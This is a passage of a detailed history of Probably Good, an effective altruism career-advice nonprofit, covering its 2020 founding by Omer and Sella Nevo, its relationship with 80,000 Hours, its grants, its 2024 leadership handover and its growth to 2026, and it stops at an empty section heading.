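# Probably Good: its founding by Omer and Sella Nevo and its leadership from 2020 to 2026

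## Why the Nevo brothers started a career advice organization (to November 2020)

Probably Good is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good. The brothers Omer and Sella Nevo announced it in November 2020 and led it until late 2024. It publishes a career guide and articles on particular lines of work, and its advisers hold individual calls with people making career decisions. In 2023 it described its aim as making this kind of advice "more accessible to more people".

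The organization came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core EA principles* include scope sensitivity, the idea that helping a thousand people matters more than helping ten, and impartiality, the idea that a stranger's welfare counts as much as a neighbour's. Principles like these lead people in the movement to compare whole problems, which they call cause areas, as well as charities or jobs. They disagree about which cause areas, such as global health, animal welfare and risks from AI, should come first. Much of the disagreement is about longtermism, the view that we should give a lot of weight to how our actions affect the distant future. Longtermists usually put preventing human extinction ahead of relieving present poverty.

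For most of the movement's history, its main source of career advice has been one organization, 80,000 Hours. According to the Wikipedia article *80,000 Hours*, it was founded in Oxford in October 2011 and named after the time a person typically spends at work over a lifetime. It publishes research, a podcast and a job board, and offers individual advice. It now focuses mainly on AI, but in 2020 its list of priorities was longer. Many people also discovered the movement through it. In a planning document on impact, the founders of Probably Good cited the movement's 2018 survey, in which more than half of the respondents named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved. Its choice of cause areas therefore mattered to people who had never asked it for advice.

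### The gap that 80,000 Hours described

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and its chief executive at the time, explained the choice in *What will 80,000 Hours provide (and not provide)*, posted on 17 April 2020 on the EA Forum, the movement's main online discussion site. Todd (2020) wrote that more than half of the organization's effort went to English speakers aged 20 to 35 who had perhaps a 5% or better chance of succeeding in one of its "priority paths", the careers it thought most valuable, such as AI policy and jobs at EA organizations. About 30% went to other ways into its priority problems, which ranged from AI and biological risks to nuclear security and extreme climate change. The last 20% covered a wider range of roles and problems.

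Todd thought this less narrow than it sounded. AI policy takes in junior government jobs, and about half of the staff at EA organizations had not attended a top-20 university. But 80,000 Hours planned no new detailed articles on global health or animal welfare, and Todd listed audiences that other groups would have to serve:

- people drawn to problems with near-term results, such as global health and factory farming
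- people who want advice in a language other than English, or about countries outside the US and UK
- people over 35, and people under 20
- people who want to donate or campaign part-time without changing careers
- people who could move to more useful work, but not in or near a priority path

Individual calls were scarce even for the people 80,000 Hours wanted to reach. Advising each person took three to four hours of staff time. The organization had advised about 200 people in 2019, expected to advise 200 to 300 in 2020, and could speak to only about 20% of those who applied. If 200 people were a fifth of the applicants, about 800 went without a call in a year. That fits Probably Good's short-term plans, in which the Nevos described hundreds of requests beyond capacity and a queue of several months.

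In the most upvoted comment under Todd's post, a former community organizer writing as weeatquince expressed disappointment. Weeatquince had met people who drifted away from the movement because they thought it was all about the long-term future, and one who had pretended to be very interested in AI to get career coaching. Others suspected a "bait and switch", in which people are invited to work out how to do good and then given an answer the movement already had.

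Todd replied that a broader 80,000 Hours would bring in more people, but it would have to spend effort on areas that its staff thought had far lower expected impact. He also thought that advisers should give their readers an honest view. He could imagine a version of 80,000 Hours that did not rank causes, but it would lose "one of the most informative parts of our advice". He did not expect breadth to fix the bait and switch either. Readers infer an organization's values from what it promotes, so promoting causes that the staff privately rate lower would lead to the same disappointment. He preferred that career advice on each cause, such as global poverty or animal welfare, come from people who prioritize that cause.

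Weeatquince disagreed with most of this, arguing that an organization can keep its own priorities separate from its advice as long as it is open about both. Civil servants have political opinions and still give ministers impartial advice, Weeatquince argued, and most local organizers have a favourite cause and still run impartial events. The comparison seems fair with regard to trust, but it does not fully answer Todd's point about information. A minister sets the goal and the official advises on how to reach it, whereas someone who asks how to do the most good is often asking which goal to choose. By 27 April the two had agreed that they differed over the trade-off between being inclusive and concentrating on the areas with the highest expected impact. The size of that trade-off depends on how much causes differ in effectiveness, which neither tried to settle in the comment thread.

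A month later Todd added a more specific list of gaps. He described one-on-one advice and headhunting as the worst bottlenecks, and global health as "perhaps the most obvious example" of a cause for someone else to take on. But he gave higher priority to filling gaps within 80,000 Hours' own priority areas. He also advised newcomers to do one thing well before broadening, because 80,000 Hours had started with too many projects at once. The Nevos accepted the invitation but disregarded much of his advice.

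### The founders in 2020

Both brothers came to career advice from other professions. Omer had co-founded and run Neowize, a startup backed by the Silicon Valley investor Y Combinator. The cosmetics company Il Makiage bought Neowize, and in 2020 Omer was Il Makiage's vice president of research and development. Sella led Google's Flood Forecasting Initiative, taught applied ethics and information security at Tel Aviv University, and advised the venture capital firm Firstime on investments meant to do good.

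The Nevo brothers came to career advice through Effective Altruism Israel. Sella had founded the group and headed its board, and Omer was a co-founder. EA Israel became an official nonprofit in the third quarter of 2020, two years after the Israeli community started. By then the brothers had been coaching people in Israel on their careers for several years. Sella later wrote that Probably Good would probably not exist without EA Israel. He still kept the two organizations separate. Probably Good took no money or resources from EA Israel, and he feared that a visible link would put off readers from other countries.

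The brothers' experience in Israel also gave them a reason of their own, which Todd's post mentioned only briefly. Sella wrote that EA organizations were investing more and more in careers in very few countries, while people elsewhere had little information to guide them. A commenter named Manuel, who had helped about 30 people plan their careers, suggested that the brothers narrow their scope, perhaps to people in Israel who had not yet settled on a cause. Sella replied that in a sense they had already done this and were moving on to the next phase. He thought it more useful to teach people anywhere how to look for opportunities in their own country than to produce finished answers for one country.

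### The announcement of 6 November 2020

In *Introducing Probably Good*, Nevo and Nevo (2020) wrote on the EA Forum that they had felt for a while that the movement needed a more generalist career organization than 80,000 Hours. After Todd's post, they asked 80,000 Hours how a new organization could fill some of the gaps. They then spent a few months planning, writing and interviewing experts.

By Omer's later account, they had approached 80,000 Hours with some worry. In June 2022 Michelle Hutchinson, who ran its one-on-one advising, urged people not to stay out of career advice for fear of intruding on its work. Nobody thinks Harvard should stop doing physics because MIT has it covered, she wrote in *80k would be happy to see more projects in the careers space* (Hutchinson, 2022). Omer commented that the team had been supportive in attitude and practical advice, and "far far nicer than you'd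 expect" towards someone proposing to compete with them. In another comment he credited "Michelle, Niel and others there" with encouragement and help during the set-up. His account is easy to believe, even though a founder has reasons to be gracious in public about a larger organization in the same field. Hutchinson and her colleague Brenton Mayer were already thanked by name in the 2020 announcement, and Todd had given Mayer's address as the contact for new project ideas.

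The founders expected the organization to do good in three ways. They gave most of their reasoning in the document on impact. First, it would direct a larger audience to high-impact careers, including people interested in global poverty, climate change, mental health or scientific research, who had little career guidance. Second, it would bring people into effective altruism who disagreed with views common in the movement but might stay if they saw their values represented. Third, it would help people move toward higher-impact careers gradually. Someone committed to working on climate change, or unwilling to move abroad, might make an easier change first and consider a larger one later.

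The Nevos offered one piece of evidence for this "foot in the door" approach, which was that local EA groups do the most direct outreach and most of them are open to different causes. They called this "at least suggestive", which seems about right, since it shows what organizers choose to do and not whether it works. The approach also comes close to what weeatquince had complained about. If an organization welcomes people interested in climate change partly hoping they will later move to another cause, some of them may feel baited. The Nevos' main protection against this was to state that hope openly.

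Three principles were to govern the work.

*Optimizing for impact* meant using evidence and analysis to look for ways to do more good, both in the organization's own work and in its advice, rather than settling for doing some good.

*Agnosticism* meant advising people with differing moral and factual views without imposing one ranking of cause areas. When a recommendation depended on an unresolved question, the brothers planned to state which assumptions made the path promising. They did not intend to be agnostic about well-established evidence or matters on which the relevant profession or academic field agreed.

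*An experimental approach* meant measuring their own results openly and dropping whatever failed, including anything in the announcement itself.

The experimental approach was part of their answer to the criticism that they were trying to do too much. Starting broadly would show which cause areas had the most unmet demand, and the organization could specialize afterwards. One possible specialty was to act as a "router", helping people with their first decisions and then referring them to experts or specialized organizations. It would send people to 80,000 Hours or to Animal Advocacy Careers, a newer organization for people who want to work for animals, if they were a good fit.

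The first plans were modest and borrowed a good deal from 80,000 Hours. The brothers were writing an introductory career guide, partly because 80,000 Hours now regarded its own 2017 guide as an older product and had revised it towards longtermism. They also wanted to update the career profiles that 80,000 Hours had stopped maintaining, which were articles assessing how much good a person can do in a given line of work. The Nevos noted that readers still sought out these pages despite a "scary disclaimer" on some of them. The brothers set themselves a minimum of seven expert interviews for advice marked as high-confidence and three for advice marked as low-confidence. They also planned to advise a few people one-on-one, partly to learn who their audience was. They hoped to have content online within one or two months, and Probably Good put up a preliminary website in early 2021.

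They published their doubts along with their plans. They did not yet know how to keep an agnostic worldview consistent, how to judge their own success, which audience to aim for, whom to hire and how fast, or how likely and serious the risks they had identified were.

### Can an adviser be useful without ranking causes?

Readers spent much of the comment thread discussing the organization's name, but some questioned the plan's agnosticism about causes, which also conflicted with Todd's argument. If a ranking of causes is among the most informative things an adviser can offer, an agnostic adviser appears to be withholding some of the most useful advice.

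Sella's replies show how the brothers meant to avoid this. Asked what they would tell someone who had already chosen global health, he used development economics as an example. The profile would list as a disadvantage that the path is promising mainly for its near-term benefits and that its long-term value is unclear, with links to further reading. The recommended process for choosing a career would also ask readers to consider who deserves moral concern, including animals and people in the future. An agnostic adviser would thus give readers the material for a ranking by explaining which paths look good under which beliefs, but would not judge which beliefs are correct.

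How much that omission matters depends on the reader. Sella pointed out that education, experience and skills tie many people to one field, so moving to a different cause area may be unlikely or even undesirable for them. A forty-year-old nurse or agronomist gains much more from hearing which jobs in global health do the most good than from hearing that AI policy ranks higher. Todd's objection is much stronger for a student with no commitments. The brothers partly conceded this, since they would strongly recommend material on comparing causes to anyone who had not yet chosen one. Their approach is weakest for readers who could still switch causes but go straight to the pages on global health. Sella accepted that they would mostly read about global health and not about whether it is the top cause.

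Sella also made an argument that does not depend on who is reading. People in the movement disagree about whether to favour measurable programmes or less certain work that might do orders of magnitude more good, and he thought this disagreement was one of the basic issues in choosing between global health and preventing extinction. He wrote that for many people on each side, a career in their present field really was the most promising thing they could do. This is a stronger claim than saying that some people will not change fields, and Todd would presumably have rejected it, given how much he thought causes differ.

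For the time being, the brothers limited their agnosticism to causes that a "non-negligible portion" of people in effective altruism found promising, which could include psychedelics, anti-ageing research or macroeconomic policy. They planned to start in areas where needs were unmet and results were easier to evaluate, such as global health and development. Another commenter, Michael, worried that an organization that brought in many people who had picked their cause more or less by chance could weaken the careful thinking that held the community together. Omer replied that most EA institutions were already broader than 80,000 Hours, and that he would not accept conclusions that people had reached "in shoddy ways".

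Some of this could be tested. Sella hoped that even someone who cared only about 80,000 Hours' priority paths would find that Probably Good sent more people into them. He proposed comparing the careers of people who discovered 80,000 Hours through Probably Good with those of people who found it in other ways. One commenter suggested a small randomized trial, with each organization sending half of a suitable group of applicants to the other. Another replied that the trial would need a very large sample because career outcomes vary so much and so many applicants would talk to both organizations. In the short term, the brothers planned to track changes in people's values, beliefs and plans, a measure Sella expected to be very noisy, and to rely on the judgement of experienced advisers.

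They meant to stay small until they had some evidence. Omer wrote that for the next few months they would not try to grow, advertise or bring in many new people. If the idea was bad, a small, unknown organization could do little harm while they found out.

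## From two founders to a small staff (November 2020 to May 2024)

### The argument over the name

The brothers had to defend the organization's name before they had a website. Michael, the commenter who had worried about newcomers choosing causes by chance, objected under the brothers' announcement that the name was vague. The charity evaluator GiveWell at least has "give" in its name, he argued, but "probably good" could describe advice on donations, relationships or what present to buy a friend. He also thought it sounded unambitious, "like shrugging and settling for something decent", and suspected that newcomers would mind this most, because people used to overconfident claims may take "probably" to mean "maybe". Michael, who was 24 and had done stand-up comedy for several years, added that "Probably Good Career Advice" sounded like a spoof or something set up by college students, and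 that older or more serious people might like it even less.

Other readers also objected to the name. One found about four million Google results for the phrase and noticed that the username was already taken on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. Another pointed out that the name could make the advice sound low-effort or, if it described the careers, imply that some of them might do harm. A third would have felt embarrassed to refer anyone to the organization. That reader had also mistaken the post's original title, "A New Career Guidance Organization: Probably Good", for a favourable review of somebody else's project, and Omer changed it.

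Omer defended the name, though. The brothers had tested it on quite a few people, including some who did not know effective altruism. To get honest answers, they had concealed that the project was theirs or had someone else ask. Michael's objections came up only rarely, and people liked the name much better than the alternatives. Omer admitted that the answers might still have been too kind. He preferred a memorable phrase, followed by a sentence of explanation, to a plain statement of what the organization does. He also liked the double meaning of "good", since the brothers wanted the advice to be both sound and morally valuable.

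One of Omer's reasons was that he did not want people to trust the advice too much. He worried more about raising expectations too high than about looking second-rate, because people who are too sure of career advice may follow it without enough thought. He argued that an organization has many ways to signal quality but very few ways to make people less certain of its advice. 80,000 Hours had stated its uncertainty clearly and repeatedly without the effect it wanted. In his own advising calls, Omer had found that if he did not set expectations in the first few minutes, he could hardly correct them after thirty.

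Michael thought this might be the best argument for the name, but saw that it could also count against it. If repeated disclaimers do not stop people from treating advice as gospel, a two-word name may not either. Omer's experience with calls partly answers this objection, since people see the name before any disclaimer. But Omer called his own evidence weak and agreed that naming was not very important as long as the brothers avoided serious pitfalls.

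Some readers liked the name. One thought it suggested that the organization wanted to increase many people's impact moderately, whereas 80,000 Hours aimed to increase fewer people's impact by a lot. That was close to what the founders intended. Another noted that Carlsberg had done well by calling its beer "probably" the best in the world. A critic replied that 75 upvotes for Michael's comment were strong evidence that many forum readers found the name off-putting. The upvotes were some evidence of this, but people also upvote comments for being well argued, and the brothers hoped to reach many people who had never visited the forum.

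Readers proposed names including Good Careers, Worthy Pursuits and Probably Better, though Omer expected people to respond to the last with "better than what?" Sella ruled out a public poll because founders of other EA organizations had advised against it, but said the brothers would look into ways of testing a less controversial name. On 1 April 2021, Sella joined in the teasing by co-writing *Announcing "Naming What We Can"!* (Kadosh, EdoArad and colleagues, 2021), an April Fools' post that offered to rename the movement's institutions and suggested "CrediblyGood". The brothers ultimately kept the original name, and Probably Good was still publishing under it in January 2026.

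### The first website and the date of the founding

Probably Good put its first website online on 1 March 2021, in what the founders called an early alpha version. This first material had taken nearly four months to appear, longer than they had hoped, though the brothers rounded this to three in their post. The site held the beginning of the career guide and two career profiles, one on nonprofit entrepreneurship and one on development economics. They described it as a minimal viable product, the smallest version of a product that can test an idea, but admitted that "this version is not even viable yet". The site was not comprehensive or fully worked out, and they shared it mainly to get feedback.

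The most detailed feedback came from an economist who had left academic development work for the private sector. The two founders had to learn about the field from interviews, but the economist saw nothing "blatantly inaccurate" in the profile and wished it had been available before starting a PhD. The economist did want more on the management side of the job, such as hiring and supervising people in distant countries, which had put them off the career. Sella replied that he had cut some of these points for brevity and that others had not come up in the interviews.

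The economist also questioned whether development work matters only in the near term. The brothers had planned to list unclear long-term value as a disadvantage of this path. The economist answered that nobody knows, that development economists are the right people to find out, and that some historical research suggests very long-lasting effects. One study found that a forced labour system in Peru, which ended in 1812, still lowers household consumption by 25%. The economist still guessed that better health and incomes today probably would not change the far future much. An agnostic adviser cannot avoid judgements like this one, because telling readers which assumptions a path depends on requires deciding how seriously to take each of them.

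Probably Good was announced in 2020 and launched its first website in 2021, so either year can reasonably be given as its founding date. The year 2020 seems more accurate for the organization itself, which had a name, two founders and published plans by 6 November. The public could not read its guide and profiles until March 2021.

### Volunteers, employees and the first two grants

For more than a year the founders had no employees. Omer appealed for volunteers on 25 May 2021, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's list of posts about Probably Good. The organization wanted copy-editors, and researchers who could review the literature on how much good various careers do, how to enter them and how to test one's fit for them.

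Sella announced a second version of the site, the beta, on 27 October 2021. It had more than twice as much content as the alpha, with four new chapters of the guide, profiles of grantmaking and people management, and introductions to ten core concepts. Two volunteers contributed: Taylor Jones designed the site, and Dylan Balfour helped research the new profiles. Probably Good asked people to share the beta widely, which it had not done with the alpha. Omer had promised in the announcement thread not to seek growth for a few months, and the founders had waited almost a year.

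Sella still wrote that the "vast majority of people" would benefit more from starting with 80,000 Hours. He suggested starting with Probably Good only for a specific reason, such as an aversion to longtermism. By then the founders had close relations with the larger organization, and Michelle Hutchinson of 80,000 Hours sat on their advisory board with Julia Wise and Joey Savoie.

In the same post Sella advertised paid jobs, including for researchers, copy editors and career mentors. In February 2022 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, awarded Probably Good $300,000 for general support. Sella announced the grant on 12 April 2022, writing that it would sustain the work for 18 months and that the vast majority would go towards bringing in people for research, writing and other work. Spread evenly over those 18 months, the grant came to about $16,700 a month, enough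 for only a very small team.

He introduced the first two employees in the same announcement. Balfour, the former volunteer, became the researcher while working on a PhD in philosophy at the University of Edinburgh. Anna Beth Lane, who had worked in nonprofit communications, became the copywriter. Recruiting had started before the grant, but Sella credited the grant with making a larger team possible.

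Six months later, *We're hiring! Probably Good is expanding our team* (Probably Good, 2022) advertised five more roles: an operations lead, a head of growth, a career advisor, a community manager and a web developer. The team wrote that the first two employees had "effectively" doubled its size, so until that spring it had consisted of little more than the founders. It now wanted to finish the career guide, rebrand and reach "a lot more people". All the roles were remote, and most hires would begin with a paid trial of several months. The team also valued deep familiarity with effective altruism in every role. This makes sense for people who had to apply the movement's ideas, but it may have narrowed the range of backgrounds on a team that wanted to reach well beyond the movement.

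In February 2023 Open Philanthropy made a second grant, of $455,800, to support online content such as career guides and career profiles. Three more people had joined by May, in growth, operations and advising. The match between this grant and these hires is therefore loose, since none of the three was mainly a writer or researcher. The money may have paid for the content staff already in place, while the first grant could cover any role. By September 2023 Probably Good had a team of seven:

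- Omer Nevo, co-founder and chief executive
- Sella Nevo, co-founder and head of research
- Dylan Balfour, researcher
- Anna Beth Lane, writer
- Itamar Shatz, head of growth, who had a PhD from Cambridge and wrote a widely read site on psychology and philosophy
- Thane Fowler, operations lead, who had worked in business operations and education
- Vaishnav Sunil, one-on-one advising lead, who was part of a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology working to reduce catastrophic biological risks

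### New services and the comparison with 80,000 Hours

On 16 May 2023, Probably Good announced a redesigned site, a complete career guide and five new career profiles (*Probably Good launches improved website & 1-on-1 advising*). It also opened applications for one-on-one advising calls. Advisers would help people think through their plans, introduce them to experts and opportunities, and stay available for further consultation. People who knew little about effective altruism were welcome to apply.

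Wise asked whether the calls were mainly for people early in their careers. Sunil answered that he expected to advise people of many ages and in many cause areas at first, and to use what the team learned to decide whether to specialize. This continued the founders' experimental approach from 2020. Two and a half years after the announcement, they had a finished guide but had not decided which audience their advisers should focus on.

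Another reader, Saul Munn, asked how the organization differed from 80,000 Hours. Omer replied the next day that Probably Good often worked on other cause areas, and had done a lot on global health and development. It also tried to serve people from a broader range of countries, educational backgrounds and worldviews. He said the most significant difference in its approach to advice was that it was "a lot more uncertain about things", as its name indicated. This affected its recommendations, its conversations with advisees and the career paths it was open to.

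The first two differences follow directly from the gaps Todd had described in 2020. The third is harder to assess, because 80,000 Hours also told its readers that it was uncertain, and Omer gave no example of a recommendation on which the two organizations would differ. A commenter, JoshuaBlake, asked him to be more specific about how the uncertainty changed the approach, but got no answer in the thread.

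Omer then said the most important point was that career advice of this kind was such a large field that several teams should work on it, and that Probably Good mainly aimed to do more of it, whether or not the result resembled 80,000 Hours. In 2020, when asked what the organization could achieve that 80,000 Hours could not, he had written that he did not expect much counterfactual impact, meaning good that would not have happened otherwise, in areas where the two were similar. By 2023 he was defending a second general adviser even where the two overlapped. He may well be right, given how many applicants 80,000 Hours had turned away, but his argument depends on there being enough people who would otherwise go without advice, and he gave no figures for that.

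The team kept adding services over the following year. In August 2023 it published a list of job boards for people who want to do good. In November it published a section on climate change, one of the interests the founders had thought career advisers neglected. It started a newsletter on 25 January 2024, held live conversations with outside speakers in February, and published a new series of core career advice in April.

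Probably Good launched its own job board on 6 May 2024, an idea the founders had said in 2020 they might consider later. By the launch, they were already looking for a new chief executive. Open Philanthropy followed its February 2023 grant with another $250,000, again for online content such as career guides and profiles, bringing its three grants to just over $1 million. It had listed the first two under growing and empowering the effective altruism community, but listed this one under helping people use their careers and donations to do as much good as possible, which is closer to how the Nevos had described their audience.

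## The founders hand over the leadership (2024)

### The search notice of 19 April 2024

On 19 April 2024 Probably Good advertised on the EA Forum for a "CEO / executive director" to take over from Omer Nevo. The only reason it gave for the search was that its work had been "bottlenecked by management capacity". The organization did not elaborate, and the phrase could mean that the founders had too little time or that they wanted someone with different skills.

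The new leader would work remotely, report to a board of directors and bring a "founder's mindset" to deciding what Probably Good should do next. These requirements are somewhat in tension, because fixing a shortage of management takes someone who can hire and supervise people, while a founder's mindset suggests someone willing to change the plan. Plenty of planning remained, since a year earlier the advisers had not settled on an audience.

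The notice also listed more than 100,000 page views for the site in 2023 and a 449% rise in its monthly unpaid traffic over a year. The page views come to about 275 a day, from fewer people, since one reader may open several pages. The rise means that traffic was about five and a half times as high as a year before, but the percentage is hard to interpret without a starting level, and the comparison probably starts before the site had a complete career guide.

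Probably Good's most interesting estimate was that about $1 of extra advertising would get a new user to read an entire article that they would not otherwise have read. This is a marginal cost, so it excludes the cost of writing the article, and it would probably rise as the advertisements reached less interested people. The estimate also doesn't measure what readers do next. If one reader in 1,000 moved to a much more useful career as a result, each move would cost $1,000 in advertising, which would be very good value, but if only one in 100,000 did, each would cost $100,000.

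Probably Good did not estimate that rate, but its later figures suggest that it knew of few such moves. In *We grew ~10x last year, and are now planning for the next*, Probably Good (2026) counted more than 85 people whom it had helped into impactful careers since the handover. It described this as 17 times the result for its previous evaluation period, which implies about five people in that period. The true number may have been higher, because readers who never get in touch are very hard to trace. Still, the traffic figures were much better evidence that Probably Good could find readers than that it changed their careers.

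### The grant and the order of events

Open Philanthropy made its third grant in May 2024, a month after the search began. In September it awarded $2 million over two years, almost twice the value of its first three grants combined. This was an average of about $83,000 a month, five times the monthly value of the 2022 grant. The new grant was for general support, so Probably Good could spend it on advising, the job board or management as well as on articles.

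Probably Good later dated the grant to late 2024 and wrote that its co-founders had moved to a "newly established board". After an "extensive search", they selected Itamar Shatz, the head of growth, as executive director. The organization gave no date for either step. Shatz was in the job by 5 December 2024, when Probably Good's job-site advertisement for a *Groups and/or Advising Lead* mentioned a "substantial new grant" and a "new Executive Director". The search therefore took less than eight months.

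Without a date for Shatz's appointment, we cannot tell whether Open Philanthropy knew who would lead the organization when it made the $2 million grant. If it knew, the grant partly reflected confidence in Shatz; otherwise, it reflected confidence in what the founders had built and trust that they would find a good successor.

The December advertisement gives some idea of how the new leadership wanted to use the money. Probably Good was looking for someone to advise people individually, run workshops with university and effective altruism groups, and work with other organizations on the job board. It was willing to split the job between two people and was also hiring a developer. In 2022 it had valued deep familiarity with effective altruism in every role. Now it asked for this mainly for the work with groups, while an adviser needed enough interest in different cause areas to learn about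 them. This seems a sensible change for an organization that wanted to advise people outside the movement.

### The new board

The new board belonged to a new legal entity, a US foundation formed in 2024 with an address in San Francisco. According to its 2024 tax return, reproduced in the nonprofit database Siviq, the foundation received a $1 million grant that year but had no employees or expenses, and it did not begin operating until January 2025. The grant was exactly half of Open Philanthropy's $2 million, so it was probably the first of two yearly payments, although the return does not identify the donor. Probably Good had employed people since 2022, so some other entity must have paid them and held the earlier grants.

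The search notice had said in April that the new leader would report to a board. The founders may have meant the board they were about to set up, or an earlier one. Either way, it was different from the 2021 advisory board, because a board of directors is legally responsible for the organization and oversees the person who runs it, rather than only giving advice.

The return lists four directors:

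- Sella Nevo, president
- Omer Nevo, secretary and treasurer
- Anna Christina Thorsheim
- Iddan Golomb

One of the four was a former director, and the board had three voting members. The return does not show which one had left, but it was probably Thorsheim or Golomb, since both brothers held offices. If so, the founders had two of the three votes. The board may have changed since then.

A founders' majority on the board would make the handover less complete than it first appears. The brothers no longer ran Probably Good from day to day, but together they could outvote the remaining director on any decision, including the executive director's pay. The tax return lists all three voting directors as independent, but independence on this form mainly concerns whether directors receive money from the organization, and founders can qualify. The foundation disclosed that Sella and Omer are brothers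 and that it paid none of its directors. It also had a policy that directors abstain from votes in which they have a conflict of interest, which would leave one director to decide if both brothers had a conflict.

Keeping founders on the board can help, especially at a small organization whose new leader may need to ask why things were done a certain way. The usual worry is that they will protect their earlier decisions. The brothers do not seem to have done this with advising, since Probably Good later stopped the program they had started and rebuilt it almost from scratch.

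Sella has also worked at the Meselson Center, which studies biological threats and emerging technologies at the US research organization RAND. Omer co-founded Irregular, an AI security company. Probably Good did not mention these jobs in the search notice or in its 2026 account of the handover. The only reason it gave for seeking a new leader was the shortage of management capacity.

### Itamar Shatz

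Shatz had been on the staff since at least May 2023. He is a social scientist, and his University of Cambridge staff profile, *Itamar Shatz*, describes research that uses statistical and computational methods to study large collections of language data. He writes Effectiviology, a site on psychology and philosophy, and Solving Procrastination, a site on why people put things off and how they can stop. His publisher, Penguin, says in *Itamar Shatz, Ph.D* that millions of people have read his practical writing.

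While running Probably Good, he has continued to teach research methods at Cambridge, where he is an affiliated lecturer. His book *Solving Procrastination* came out on 25 August 2026. According to the University of Cambridge's *Procrastination* (2026), the book divides procrastinators into nine types, such as perfectionists and rebels, and draws on hundreds of studies to suggest what each type can do.

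This background suits an organization that turns research into practical advice for a large online audience. The founders had also been able to watch Shatz work for at least a year. As head of growth, he was responsible for the traffic growth they cited in the search notice, so some of the evidence they used to attract outside candidates also counted in his favour. It was weaker evidence that he could relieve the management bottleneck. His Cambridge and Penguin biographies cover his research, teaching and writing, and do not mention experience running an organization.

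### Why search openly and then hire an insider?

When Probably Good described the search in May 2026, the commenter SiobhanBall asked how many people had applied and how much staff time the process had taken. SiobhanBall was generally sympathetic to internal hires and closed rounds, where an organization considers only people it has invited, because they might save time and money. Probably Good replied the same day, discussing hiring in general but giving neither figure.

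Its first argument was that an internal round makes little sense for a "tiny org with only 1-2 potential hires", since there is hardly anyone to compare. A closed round can work only if the organization is confident that it already knows the right people to invite. Probably Good thought this was a risky assumption for a small organization, and more so for a leadership role, because hiring well is important and difficult.

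The second argument was that a narrower search saves less time than people expect. Someone has to write the job description however many people apply. An organization can also decide in advance how many interviews to hold, so that more applicants give it a better choice of people to interview without adding to the interviewing time.

This is a good argument about the organization's own time, although someone still has to read the extra applications. The possible gain is also large compared with the cost of a search. The organization had $1 million a year to spend, so a leader who made it even 10% more effective would add the equivalent of $100,000 a year. A modest chance of finding someone clearly better than Shatz would have been enough to make an open search worthwhile.

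But the argument leaves out the burden on other applicants. If 100 people each spent five hours applying for a job that went to an insider, that is 500 hours in total. Some might reasonably wonder how open the contest was, particularly as the founders knew Shatz's work first-hand but had to judge most outsiders from applications and interviews. It would help to know how many people applied and how many outsiders reached the final stage.

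Another drawback of the search, which Probably Good did not discuss, was delay. The founders could presumably have promoted Shatz within weeks if they had considered only their own staff. Instead they searched for several months, while they believed that a lack of management was holding the organization back.

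## Growth under the new executive director (2025 to December 2026)

### More staff and a rebuilt advising program

Probably Good started the new period by hiring. *Probably Good is hiring for multiple roles*, posted on 12 December 2024, advertised for the adviser and developer Probably Good had wanted earlier that month, and for an early-career generalist to help with operations, marketing and content. *We're hiring an Operations Specialist & a Marketer / Head of Growth* followed in July 2025. The operations specialist would upgrade the advising systems, among other things. Itamar Shatz had been head of growth before he became executive director. By August Probably Good also wanted part-time contractors to check job listings that software had collected from the web, according to its *Job Board Support Contractor* posting.

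The organization names few of these people on its public pages. Tom Rowlands, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, was a senior adviser at Probably Good by April 2026.

The advising program changed most. Probably Good stopped the program its founders had opened in 2023 and restarted it "(almost) from scratch". On 18 April 2025, it reopened applications to people at any career stage with an interest in any of a range of cause areas, whether they had a plan to check or were only beginning to look. It thanked 80,000 Hours for advice that had been "instrumental in shaping" the new program. A reader who asked whether to go to Probably Good, 80,000 Hours or both was told to "simply apply to both". This is sensible advice for an applicant, since both services are free, but it left open whether Probably Good would direct each person to the most suitable adviser, as the founders had considered in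 2020.

Probably Good reported in *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (November 2025) that it had roughly doubled its advising capacity. By May 2026 it had hired two advisers and held more than 500 calls, or about 40 a month if all of them took place after the relaunch. For comparison, the four advisers at 80,000 Hours aimed for roughly 300 calls in the first quarter of 2026, or about 100 a month.

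The advisers also ran workshops and searched for job candidates on behalf of employers. *New workshops on how to have a more impactful career* (May 2025) offered three free sessions to local groups and conferences. One introduced newcomers to the idea that some careers do far more good than others, another helped people compare specific paths, and the third covered job applications. Over the following year, Probably Good ran 18 workshops for more than 380 participants. It also made more than 240 referrals to employers for 11 roles, but did not report how many of those roles went to someone it had referred.

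Probably Good then paused both programs so that the advisers, who had been running them "on a very part-time basis", could concentrate on advising. This brought it somewhat closer to Benjamin Todd's 2020 advice that newcomers do one thing well before broadening. The pause didn't quite fit the founders' idea of an experimental approach, because they had promised to drop whatever failed. Probably Good lacked staff time for these programs but still thought that more ambitious versions were probably worth pursuing.

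### The job board

The job board grew faster than anything else. It had more than 800 roles in October 2025, about three times the original number, according to *We're scaling our job board to help people find impactful roles*. *Probably Good's Quick takes* reported more than 1,200 in January 2026 and more than 1,600 in May. Probably Good aimed to add causes, regions and employers that get too little attention in effective altruism. The board had outgrown its systems, so on 8 April Probably Good replaced it with a version with a better interface and better email alerts.

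Probably Good published two growth rates for its job board that look very different, within a month of each other. *Launching a massively improved version of our job board* (April 2026) reported that the board had grown more than fivefold in 12 months, to well over 100,000 clicks on roles. In May, the organization reported more than 150,000 clicks a year, 38 times the figure for the previous period.

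The April and May comparisons can both be true. The April comparison implies roughly 20,000 clicks in the preceding 12 months, and the May comparison implies about 4,000 in the earlier evaluation period. The job board opened only in May 2024, so if the earlier period ended when the large grant arrived that autumn, it included just a few months of clicks on a new, short list of jobs. The April figure is more informative because it compares equal lengths of time. Some of that growth must also come from the longer list, since the number of roles more than quadrupled between the board's early days and January 2026.

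A click shows only that somebody opened an advertisement, so its value depends on the quality of the job. In July 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism reported in *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles* that its own board had begun to take listings from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good. It described 80,000 Hours as focusing more on AI safety and Probably Good as having a broader definition of impactful roles than its own. Probably Good defended this breadth in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. It wrote that users can filter for the roles it is most confident about, but that many people would do better to look at other roles too, once they consider their own fit and what would happen without them. This seems right, because a good applicant for a little-known job may add more than the hundredth good applicant for a famous one. But the total of 150,000 clicks gives equal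 weight to the roles Probably Good is most confident about and the rest.

### The assessment of May 2026

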